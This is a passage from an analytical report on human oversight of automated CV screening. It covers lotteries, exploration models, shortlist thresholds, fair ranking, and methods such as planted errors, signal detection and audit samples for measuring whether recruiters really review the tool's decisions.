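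*Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* (Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) gives a mathematical argument for the lottery. Suppose a score is calibrated, meaning that of the people given a 30% chance of being suitable, 30% are. Choosing at random among applicants with the same score then doesn't lower the expected number of suitable people on the list. If many applicants share the same score, the shortest list that contains, on average, enough suitable people consists of everyone above a threshold and a random selection of those exactly on it.

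Lotteries also help when several employers use the same tool. If five employers draw separately from the band and each gives an applicant a 20% chance of being read, the chance that at least one reads her application is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If all five used the same exact ranking and cut-off, her application could go unread at every one.

Bands add almost no reading time, but they discard useful information if the tool can distinguish between people in the same band. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, methods that grouped people into bins needed longer shortlists than a precise threshold did, except when the scores were pure noise. Colour labels can also do harm, as with the ICO's manager who barely glanced at applicants labelled red. Someone ranked 6,000th may be several bands below the one where the lottery is held, and the applications of those who lose the draw still go unread.

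### Reserving time for uncertain applicants

An employer can reach further down the list by setting aside time to read some applications that the ranking would exclude. The easiest way to choose them is at random. Ten extra hours would cover 120 of the 8,800 unread applications and find about five suitable people. That is a far lower rate than in the top 1,200, where half are suitable, and each low-ranked applicant would have only a 1.4% chance of being read. The main benefit is that the random draw can also serve as an audit sample for finding the tool's mistakes.

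A more efficient method is to identify applicants for whom the tool's predictions are uncertain. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) compare hiring to a gambler's choice between exploiting the slot machine that has paid best so far and exploring one she knows less about. An ordinary learned model only exploits. It favours people who resemble past successes, so the employer never learns about people unlike them.

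The researchers built a model that adds a bonus for uncertainty. In simplified form:

priority = estimated chance of being hired + *c* × uncertainty

The number *c* determines how much the model explores. Suppose one applicant resembles hundreds of earlier candidates, and the model estimates her chance at 12%, give or take 1 percentage point. Another has an unusual background and an estimate of 9%, give or take 6 points. An ordinary model ranks the first applicant higher. With *c* = 1, their priorities are 13% and 15%, so the second gets the interview. The result is used to update the model. If people with similar backgrounds keep failing, its estimates for them become more certain and it stops favouring them.

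Li and colleagues tested this on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. The company rejected 95% of applicants after reading their CVs and hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary learned model | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
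| Model with uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |

Both models chose better than the recruiters by this measure, but the ordinary model more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic. Adding the uncertainty bonus greatly increased this share, but led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary model did. The share also exceeded the recruiters' figure when the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and gender from the model with the bonus.

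These are simulations using past data, and nobody knows how people the company never interviewed would have done. The researchers estimated this from interviewed applicants with similar records. The method works if screeners didn't act on important information missing from the data, which is plausible here because they never met the applicants and saw mostly standardised information. As a check, the researchers compared strict and lenient screeners, since the company had assigned applicants to them at random. The strict screeners' picks did no better, so they don't seem to have had special insight. But if the company never interviewed a certain kind of applicant, the researchers have no similar records from which to estimate how she would have done.

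The models also learned from the company's hiring decisions, so they may have picked up its interviewers' prejudices. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a few of the people hired, and these gave weak evidence that the models' rankings matched job performance.

The exploring model is still an automated ranking. It moves some applicants up, but the rest can still be rejected without human review. An employer that wants more human review could use the model to choose which low-ranked applications a recruiter reads. This might help the graduate with little work experience if the tool had data on few people like her. If it had data on thousands and gave them wrong scores with high confidence, only a random draw would be likely to reach her.

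### How long the shortlist should be

Employers usually let the available reading time determine the length of the shortlist. Wang and colleagues start from the number of suitable people the list should contain. Their method, calibrated subset selection, needs a sample of earlier applicants whose suitability the employer knows. For each possible threshold *t*, the employer calculates the share of that sample who are both suitable and score at least *t*. It then chooses the highest threshold that meets this condition:

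share suitable and scoring at least *t* ≥ *k*/*m* + √(ln(2/α) ÷ 2*n*)

Here *k* is the number of suitable people wanted, *m* is the size of the pool, *n* is the size of the sample, and α is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The square root is a safety margin that shrinks as the sample grows.

Suppose the company with 10,000 applicants wants 600 suitable people on its shortlist and accepts a 10% risk. The first term is 0.06. With a sample of 10,000, the margin is about 0.012, so the list must be long enough to include around 720 of the 1,000 suitable applicants. The top 1,200 include only 600, so recruiters would have to read further. With a sample of 1,000, the margin rises to 0.039 and the list must include almost all the suitable applicants. With a sample of 500, no threshold works, so the company's evidence can't support the guarantee.

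Wang and colleagues tested calibrated subset selection on US Census data, treating employed people as "qualified", with 100 people in each simulated pool. The method produced shortlists with enough qualified people, while several common methods produced shortlists with too few. When the model was less accurate, calibrated subset selection compensated with a longer shortlist. It guarantees enough qualified people only on average over many pools, so a particular shortlist can still have too few.

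The method can also set a separate threshold for each group. A group for which the tool's predictions are less certain then gets a longer list, so the employer has more applications to read. Thresholds that depend on race or sex may be unlawful, though. Li and colleagues note that reserving interview slots by such categories often leads to legal challenges.

The method is hard to apply because its sample must include people with low scores, and most employers don't know whether those people were suitable. They would first need to read a random selection of applications. The method also assumes that new applicants resemble earlier ones and don't adapt their applications to the tool, which is doubtful now that language models can tailor a CV. Its guarantee covers only whether the employer gets enough suitable people, so a suitable applicant who scores just below the threshold is still excluded.

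### Fairness constraints on the ranking

Another approach is to reorder the list so that each group appears near the top in reasonable numbers. If 40% of the qualified applicants are women, for example, a rule might require about four women in the top ten and forty in the top hundred. The software fills each group's places with its highest-scoring members.

LinkedIn rebalanced the candidate lists in its search tool for recruiters. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi report a live test in which the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no significant change in the company's business metrics. LinkedIn then extended the system to all users of the tool. This is good evidence that a large platform can rebalance its lists without hurting its business, but it doesn't show whether recruiters hired a more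 balanced group.

People choosing from a fair ranking can undo some of its effect. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) studied gender on online hiring platforms and found that fair ranking generally raised the selection rates of under-represented candidates, but the effect depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles. In the experiment by Fabris and colleagues, a ranking that favoured non-European candidates only brought them level with Europeans, which is consistent with people undoing some of the ranking's effect.

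Reordering adds no reading time, but recruiters still leave the same number of applications unread. It helps an applicant only if it moves her above the point where recruiters stop reading, and who moves that far up within each group still depends on the original score. A woman ranked 6,000th because the tool misjudged her experience would probably stay near the bottom, behind higher-scoring women.

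### Time, authority and written reasons

None of these designs will work if recruiters have too little time for each file. Li and colleagues cite a study of software hiring in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a CV, slightly less than the 36 seconds the company could give each file if it opened all 10,000 in its 100 hours. Among the people interviewed by the company in Li's study, how strongly recruiters would have favoured them was almost unrelated to whether they were eventually hired. An employer that pays for a quick human look at everyone may therefore get little for its money. It should test different reading times to find when recruiters' judgements begin to agree with each other and with later results.

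A recruiter also needs authority to advance any applicant, whatever their ranking, without a manager's approval. The employer can make this authority usable by keeping some interview slots open until the review of low-ranked applications is over. It should treat an interview that doesn't lead to a hire as normal, because a recruiter who gets blamed for one will soon stop overriding the ranking.

Many employers ask for written reasons only when someone departs from the tool's recommendation. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may then leave a bad output alone because they don't want to file a report or can't think of a good explanation. The employer can avoid this by requiring a short reason for every decision, including those that agree with the tool. Writing reasons for 1,200 applications would take ten hours at 30 seconds each.

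For the other 8,800, the system should offer an accurate reason code, such as "not read: below the reading limit". Without it, recruiters will pick something like "insufficient experience" for people whose experience they never looked at. The accurate code takes no longer to select, and it lets the employer count how many applicants were rejected without anyone reading their applications.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest other ways to improve how managers use discretion, including more feedback on how hires turn out and limits on managers who make many bad exceptions. Limits make sense for final hiring decisions when the employer has a test that predicts performance, but when recruiters are still reading applications, limits would discourage them from looking beyond the top of the list.

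### Declaring the rejection automated

An employer could also stop claiming that a person makes every decision. Before people apply, it would tell them that software scores applications and rejects those below a cut-off. In the rejection email, it would say that nobody had read the application, give the main reasons for the score, and include a link to contest the result. A recruiter who could offer an interview would then read each contested application while interview slots remained, preferably without seeing the score.

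Reviewing applications on request could be a better use of reading time than a random draw, because applicants know things about themselves that the tool may have missed. Suppose that 15% of the 400 suitable people below the cut-off ask for a review, and 4.5% of the other 8,400 do. That makes 438 requests, 60 of them from suitable people. A random draw of 438 applications would include about 20 suitable people. But suitable people may not be more likely to ask, and the advantage could disappear if requests come mainly from people who are confident or know their rights.

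Openness also makes it harder for the employer to blame a recruiter. An employer that says software rejected the graduate has to defend the software, which is the kind of institutional responsibility Green wants. Applicants also get what organisational psychologists call informational justice, which Mujtaba and Mahapatra define as candid, thorough and timely explanation of procedures and outcomes.

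Green is sceptical of human review after an automated decision. Such review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know their rights or lack the means to use them, and a remedy can take a long time. He also doubts that the reviewer will judge the tool's output well. A link in the rejection email, a short deadline and reserved interview slots would reduce the burden and the delay. Hiding the score from the recruiter who does the review might help with the last problem, but the recruiter could still be a poor judge of applicants.

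Employers have reasons to avoid such openness. Mujtaba and Mahapatra cite a 2023 finding that 71% of Americans opposed AI making final hiring decisions, so an honest notice might deter good applicants. The law is also a bigger obstacle in the EU than in Britain, because an employer in the EU would need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

The reading costs for the company with 10,000 applicants compare as follows, at five minutes per application and leaving out the cost of writing notices and explanations:

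| Arrangement | Reading hours | What the applicant ranked 6,000th gets |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top 1,200 and reject the rest in bulk | 100 | A rejection that appears to come from a person |
| The same, plus 120 random applications | 110 | A 1.4% chance of a reader |
| Read the top 1,200, declare the other rejections automated, and review the 5% who ask | 137 | An honest explanation, and a reader if she asks |
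| Read every application | 833 | A reader |

An employer with 200 applicants can read every application, which is probably easier than setting up notices and a review procedure. If there are 10,000, telling applicants that software makes the decision and letting them contest it helps low-ranked applicants more than any other arrangement the employer is likely to pay for, provided that the tool is sound and someone really reads the contested applications. This doesn't help suitable applicants who accept a rejection without contesting it, so the employer should also read a random sample of the uncontested applications.

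## How to measure whether oversight is real

An employer could adopt every design in the previous section and still not know whether its reviewers change anything. To find out, it has to estimate what would have happened to applicants without the reviewers.

### Two causal questions

An evaluation should first establish whether an applicant's result would have been different if the employer had followed the tool without a reviewer. It should then establish whether the result would have been different if the same application had received another score.

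Removing the recruiter would change nothing for the graduate ranked 6,000th, but a much higher score could have got her an interview, so the tool determined her result. If she had ranked 150th and the recruiter had read her application and rejected her, the recruiter would have changed the result, because the tool alone would have sent her to interview. Her score would still have mattered, because it got her application read.

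Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same applicant, so an employer can only estimate the difference for groups, by comparing similar applicants whom it treated differently, preferably by random assignment. Most figures employers already collect don't involve such a comparison.

A reviewer can also change results for the worse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, an employer needs to know whether reviewers change results and whether those changes are improvements.

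### Share read and time per file

The share of applications that recruiters read is the easiest measure to calculate, and an employer should calculate it separately for each score band. Suppose the tool in the 10,000-applicant example marks 1,000 people green, 2,000 amber and 7,000 red. The recruiters read all the green applications, 200 of the amber ones and none of the red ones. The overall share is 12%, but the shares by band are 100%, 10% and 0%. The ICO says meaningful involvement must apply to every candidate and not only to high scorers, so the 0% for the red band matters more than the overall 12%.

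If recruiters opened none of the applications, they cannot have considered any of them. A high share of opened applications is much weaker evidence that they did, since a recruiter can open a file without reading it. The share also depends on what counts as opening. Kaya and Bogers report that for each vacancy at Jobindex, the Danish job portal, recruiters saw an average of 105.7 CVs, clicked on 23.7 for more detail, and contacted 22.95 people. "Saw" means that a short extract appeared in the recruiter's search results. Counting each extract as an opened CV would give a figure more than four times as high as counting clicks.

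Time per file can rule out some claims of careful reading. A recruiter who closes a 900-word application after 20 seconds would have had to read 2,700 words a minute to finish it, roughly ten times the normal speed. The spread of times is more useful than the average, because the average can hide very short reviews. If recruiters spend 30 seconds on each of 900 files and 18.5 minutes on each of the other 300, the average is five minutes.

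A long review time doesn't prove much, because the recruiter may have left the file open while away. A short one may be reasonable if the applicant lacks a licence that the job requires. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time per job during busy periods, so an employer that measures only a quiet month will overestimate how long its recruiters usually spend.

### What a 2% override rate can mean

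The same override rate can result from excellent oversight or from almost none. Suppose recruiters review 1,200 recommendations and override 24 of them, or 2%. If the tool made 24 mistakes and the recruiters corrected exactly those, both the tool and the oversight are excellent. But if the tool made 240 mistakes and the recruiters paid no attention, overriding 24 recommendations more or less at random, they would have corrected about five mistakes and added about 19, leaving about 254.

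*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The report notes that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about whether the officers were using their own judgement. A high override rate would also be ambiguous. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections don't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases.

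The rate becomes more informative when an employer splits it by direction and by rank. A ranked list with 300 interview slots implies that the top 300 should get them. Suppose the recruiters read the top 1,200 applications, reject 100 of the top 300, and invite 100 people from further down instead:

| Rank | Applicants | Overrides | Direction | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | 300 | 100 | Down | 33% |
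| 301–1,200 | 900 | 100 | Up | 11% |
| 1,201–10,000 | 8,800 | 0 | None | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | Both | 2% |

The overall rate is 2% again, but these recruiters are far from passive with the 1,200 applications they read. A rate for those applications alone would be 17%, but it would leave out the 8,800 they did not read.

Even a detailed breakdown doesn't show whether the overrides were right. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, says organisations should log each override with the reviewer's reasons. Someone else can use those reasons to judge a sample of the overrides, but an employer has to run a test to learn what reviewers missed.

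### Hiding and altering the score

An employer can estimate how much the score affects recruiters' decisions by changing it at random. To do this safely, it can ask recruiters to decide as usual on applications from a closed vacancy, so that the results affect nobody.

Suppose a company randomly divides 600 old applications into three equal groups. Recruiters see no score for the first group, a score of 40 for the second and a score of 70 for the third, regardless of the tool's original scores. They choose to invite 50% of the first group, 30% of the second and 60% of the third. The invitation rate is 30 percentage points higher with a score of 70 than with a score of 40, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 39 points. Because the applications were assigned randomly, this suggests that changing the score from 40 to 70 would change the decision for an estimated 30% or more of applications.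 Compared with showing no score, showing a 40 lowered the invitation rate by 20 points, while showing a 70 raised it by 10.

Some influence from the score is reasonable. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) mathematically models a person and a system judging the same case. The person does best by leaning towards the system's answer, because it contains information. Recruiters in the trial could not have known that their scores were meaningless. The company should therefore look separately at applications that clearly contradict the score. If obviously excellent applicants get an interview whether they score 40 or 70, and the score affects only borderline cases, recruiters are using it mostly to break ties. If excellent applicants don't get an interview because they scored 40, recruiters are deferring to the score.

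This version of the trial makes recruiters decide on every application, so it can't measure how a low rank affects whether anyone reads an application. To measure that, the company would give recruiters a long list and a realistic time limit, showing some recruiters the true order and others a shuffled one. It could then compare how often recruiters open the same application when it is near the top and when it is near the bottom.

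With live applications, the company can hide some scores at random without much risk, but it shouldn't lower anyone's score. It can also have recruiters record a decision before the score appears, which the EDPS suggests as a way to detect automation bias. If a recruiter changes 150 of her 1,200 decisions after seeing the score, 140 of them towards the tool's recommendation, the company can estimate the tool's influence from ordinary work. But she knows that a score is coming and that someone is recording her changes, so she may change fewer decisions than she otherwise would.

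### Planting known errors

The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which keeps airport security staff alert during hours of looking at X-rays of harmless bags. It inserts fictional weapons into the images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed one. The ICO's toolkit suggests something similar for AI decisions, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, apparently to see whether reviewers will disagree with the AI.

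To test oversight of hiring, the company needs applications whose correct assessment is already known. It could ask several experienced recruiters to read a set of old applications independently, and keep the ones they all agree on. It would then give some clearly suitable applicants low scores and some clearly unsuitable ones high scores.

Suppose the company plants 50 such errors among 500 correctly ranked applications. Reviewers correct 10 of the 50 errors (20%) and wrongly override 10 of the 500 correct rankings (2%). Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, calls the first percentage the hit rate and the second the false-alarm rate. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to oversight. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, from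 response bias, which is how readily they report one given the same evidence. The usual measures are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, where 50% is 0, 20% is −0.84 and 2% is −2.05. So the sensitivity d′ is −0.84 + 2.05, or about 1.2, and the criterion c is (0.84 + 2.05)/2, or about 1.4. A d′ of 0 would mean reviewers couldn't tell errors from correct rankings. A positive c means they lean towards accepting the tool's rankings. These reviewers have some ability to recognise errors but need a lot of evidence before they act.

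| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct rankings overridden | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides at random | 2% | 2% | 0 | 2.1 |
| The reviewers in the example | 20% | 2% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Equally able but more suspicious | 73% | 27% | 1.2 | 0 |
| Very perceptive | 90% | 1% | 3.6 | 0.5 |

The third row shows what might happen if a manager told the same reviewers to be more critical. They would correct about 36 of the 50 errors but spoil about 136 of the 500 correct rankings. To do better overall, they need higher sensitivity, which might come from more time per file or from training on the tool's real mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which the overseers were language models, also distinguishes seeing errors better from becoming more suspicious, and notes that a single accuracy figure can't separate the two. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found, for example, that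 people's accuracy was similar with and without AI recommendations, but that the recommendations made them settle for less evidence.

Accepting most of the tool's recommendations isn't always wrong, either. The reviewers in the example corrected ten errors and introduced ten, so the list was no more accurate after their review. If the tool were wrong less often than about one time in eleven, the same reviewers would introduce more errors than they corrected. That would do more harm than good if both kinds of mistake mattered equally. Often they don't, because an unnecessary interview usually does less harm than a missed applicant, so the company should count upward and downward corrections separately.

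Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate. The true hit rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%, which puts d′ between about 0.8 and 1.6. If reviewers catch none of the errors, or all of them, the formula gives no finite answer. A common correction adds half to the number of hits and one to the number of planted errors, and does the same for false alarms. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction for judgements of whether a teammate is human.

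The company also has to plant errors below the point where recruiters stop reading. Suppose it plants 25 in the part of the list they read and 25 further down, and all ten corrections come from the first part. The reviewers caught 40% of the errors in the part they read and none of the others. The combined rate of 20% understates their skill and obscures the main problem, which is that they don't review the rest of the list. Gaube and colleagues write that monitoring requires the relevant information to be available, and the overseer to notice it and interpret it correctly. The first of these preconditions isn't met when a recruiter never opens an application.

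Testing whether reviewers notice unfairness is harder, because the company must first choose a standard of fairness, as Langer and colleagues point out. One reviewer might object to a ranking because women are 40% of applicants but only 20% of the top group. Another might object only if a woman ranks below a man with the same qualifications. If the company hasn't told them which standard applies, an objection that one reviewer considers correct may be a false alarm to the other.

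### Reading a sample of the rejected

None of these tests shows how many suitable people the company is rejecting. To find that out, it needs an audit sample, a random draw of rejected applications that someone reviews from scratch.

Suppose the company draws 300 of its 8,800 unread applications at random, and recruiters read them without seeing the scores. At five minutes each, this takes 25 hours. If they find 14 suitable people, or 4.7%, the company can estimate that it missed about 410 suitable people in all:

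14 ÷ 300 × 8,800 ≈ 410

The usual 95% range for the number of suitable applicants the tool missed is roughly 200 to 620, or about 250 to 680 with a formula better suited to small counts. The recruiters found 600 suitable people in the top 1,200, so the tool missed somewhere between a quarter and half of all the suitable applicants. This range is wide, but the company previously had no estimate. To halve it, the company would have to read about 1,200 applications, which would take 100 hours. If the recruiters had found nobody suitable in the 300, the company could be fairly confident that the tool had missed fewer than about 90 people.

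It could draw more heavily from the ranks just below the cut-off, where suitable people are probably more common, but then it must weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose it finds 12 suitable people in 150 applications from the next 1,800 ranks, and two in 150 from the remaining 7,000. The estimates are 144 and 93, or 237 in total. Treating the 300 applications as one simple random sample would wrongly give 410 again.

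Software can also select applications for review where the hiring tool's decision looks likely to be wrong. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranks decisions by how strongly its method flags them for bias. In its test, reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random 5%. This finds far more of the people who need help, if the method works as well on an employer's own data. But the employer can't extrapolate from the flagged decisions to the whole pool. The method also detects only bias, so a candidate whom the tool misjudged because of an unusual CV layout might never appear near the top.

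The estimate also depends on the readers' judgement. When few applicants are suitable, even a small error rate matters. If readers wrongly approve 3% of unsuitable applicants, they will approve about nine by mistake in a sample of 300. Readers who know that an application has already failed may instead reject suitable applicants. The company should therefore mix in some applications from the top 1,200 without saying which they are. It should also have two people read each application separately, which would take 50 hours for the 300. Readers should apply the same written requirements that applied to everyone else, and the person who chose the tool shouldn't be one of them.

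Even careful readers can only say whom they would have invited, and in some studies recruiters' opinions of applicants predict later results poorly. Interviewing the 14 applicants in the same way as other candidates would be a better check. It would also be fair to them, because the company now knows it was about to reject people it considers suitable.

The best time for the audit is therefore before the rejections go out and while interview slots remain. If the jobs have been filled, the company could at least tell the 14 what happened and consider them for the next vacancy. It can't identify the other 400 or so. The EDPS raises this as a basic weakness of sampling, which doesn't protect people outside the sample. The company can partly address this by deciding in advance what result would make it read further down the list. The ICO's toolkit likewise expects organisations to document the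 sample size and acceptable error rate in their test plan.

### Selection rates at each stage

An employer that checks only whom it hired can miss an exclusion that happened much earlier. If the company in the earlier American example hires 60 of the 6,000 men and 40 of the 4,000 women, it hires 1% of each group and passes the four-fifths comparison.

| Stage | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
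|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked high enough to be read | 840 of 6,000 (14%) | 360 of 4,000 (9%) | 0.64 |
| Interviewed | 210 of 840 (25%) | 90 of 360 (25%) | 1.00 |
| Hired | 60 of 210 (29%) | 40 of 90 (44%) | 1.56 |
| From application to job | 60 of 6,000 (1%) | 40 of 4,000 (1%) | 1.00 |

The ranking put women at a disadvantage, and the interviewers happened to offset it. If recruiters had read women's applications at the same rate as men's, they would have read 560 of them instead of 360. The success of the women who were interviewed does not help the other 200 women whose applications would have been read.

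The Jobindex figures have a similar pattern. In the jobs where recruiters checked the AI's suggestions, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates was 0.659 in the AI's recommendations and 0.854 among the people recruiters contacted. Someone who saw only the second figure would think the AI was fairly balanced. Combining different jobs can hide problems too. Kaya and Bogers found that women were over-represented among the people contacted in only 13 of 87 job categories. In childcare, where women had 63.7% of the CVs, recruiters still contacted men at a higher rate.

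*Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) recommends comparing groups at each hiring stage, including their scores, withdrawals and early stops, where collecting the data is lawful and voluntary. Withdrawals matter because members of a group that often gives up during an online assessment may never receive a score. Many employers lack the data. In the Jobindex researchers' tests, gender could be inferred from first names for about 95% of people, and the inference was nearly always right. But names are a much less reliable guide to ethnicity, and they don't indicate most disabilities.

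### Records for an outside checker

An outside auditor can calculate most of these measures only if the applicant tracking system keeps the right records for every applicant, including those it rejected.

| Record | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Score and rank, as they appeared on the reviewer's screen | Calculate every other measure by band |
| Tool version, cut-off and filter settings | Tell whether a result came from the tool, its settings or a later update |
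| What each reviewer opened, when and for how long | Find decisions that nobody could have considered |
| Each decision, with its time and whether it was part of a bulk action | Match decisions to reading, and find thousands made with one click |
| The reviewer's reason | Compare the stated reason with the application |

The company should save the original score instead of recalculating it later, because the vendor may have changed the model since. It should also record what else the reviewer opened, because a recruiter who opened only the score page had nothing to compare the score with. According to Data Protection Report's summary of the ICO's 2019 advice, a review may not be meaningful unless the reviewer has information the AI doesn't consider.

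Logs can disprove oversight more reliably than they can prove it. If a system logs every time a file is opened and has no entry for an applicant before her rejection, nobody read her application in that system. But if the log shows that a recruiter had her file open for four minutes, the recruiter may have been reading it or answering email. An employer that has to prove human involvement, as Uber did in Amsterdam, would therefore need test results as well as logs.

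*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's requirements into a checklist that includes how the system logs overrides, whether reviewers can adjust a ranking outside a few predefined cases, and whether more than one person oversees each case. Adding people doesn't automatically improve oversight, however. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their oversight template for an AI that scores video interviews, they found that responsibility could become diffused between two overseers. Their sample plan has a hiring manager check individual applicants, a technician watch for shifts between groups, and compliance officers assess fairness. It requires the manager to assess every applicant, but also lists the large number of applicants and the limited time as a risk. Logging the share of applicants the manager reviewed would show whether the manager was keeping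 up.

The checker should get the raw records and choose the sample. If the company selects the files, or supplies only a summary, it can leave out unfavorable cases.

### How people game the measures

Reviewers and employers will behave differently once they know what someone is measuring. A recruiter with a target for the share of files she reads can open every file and close it again. If the employer adds a minimum time per file, she can leave each one open while she does something else. The employer could also track scrolling and mouse movements, but that is intrusive, and she can scroll without reading.

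A target for the override rate is even easier to meet. A reviewer can swap the applicants at ranks 300 and 301, who are probably equally good, and record two overrides. Productivity targets can do more damage. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients. According to the EDPS, many processed the notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

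Planted errors are harder to game, because reviewers can catch them consistently only by looking for errors. But reviewers might learn to recognise the planted files, for instance if they all come from the same old vacancy, or a manager might warn them that a test is coming. The company should tell reviewers that it runs tests, but not when, and make sure that no planted applicant takes a real person's interview slot.

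Employers have more ways to game an audit than reviewers do. They can apply a stricter standard of suitability in the audit than in ordinary screening, or delete some rejected applications before drawing the sample. They can also cite a low number of appeals as proof that rejected applicants are satisfied. *Just AI Governance* objects that people may fear complaining will count against them, and recommends also checking how accessible the procedure is, how long cases take, how many lead to a correction, and whether a different person really re-examines them.

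Combining measures that are hard to fake at the same time is one precaution against most of this. If recruiters open 95% of red files and spend three minutes on each, but correct none of the errors planted there, they probably aren't reading the files properly.

### Measurements from real employers

No employer appears to have published an audit of a sample of its unread rejections, or the results of a test with planted errors in its own hiring. Some may have run such tests privately, and a published example could easily have escaped notice.

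The published studies of real hiring cover only parts of the problem. Hoffman and colleagues measured how often managers overrode the system, but had no outcomes for the people the firms rejected. Kaya and Bogers come closest to measuring what recruiters read, but the candidates in their study had not applied for the jobs. Their records came from a working recruitment system that already logged what recruiters saw, clicked and did. An employer whose applicant tracking system logs the same things could calculate the share of candidates recruiters read in each score band without asking them to do anything new.
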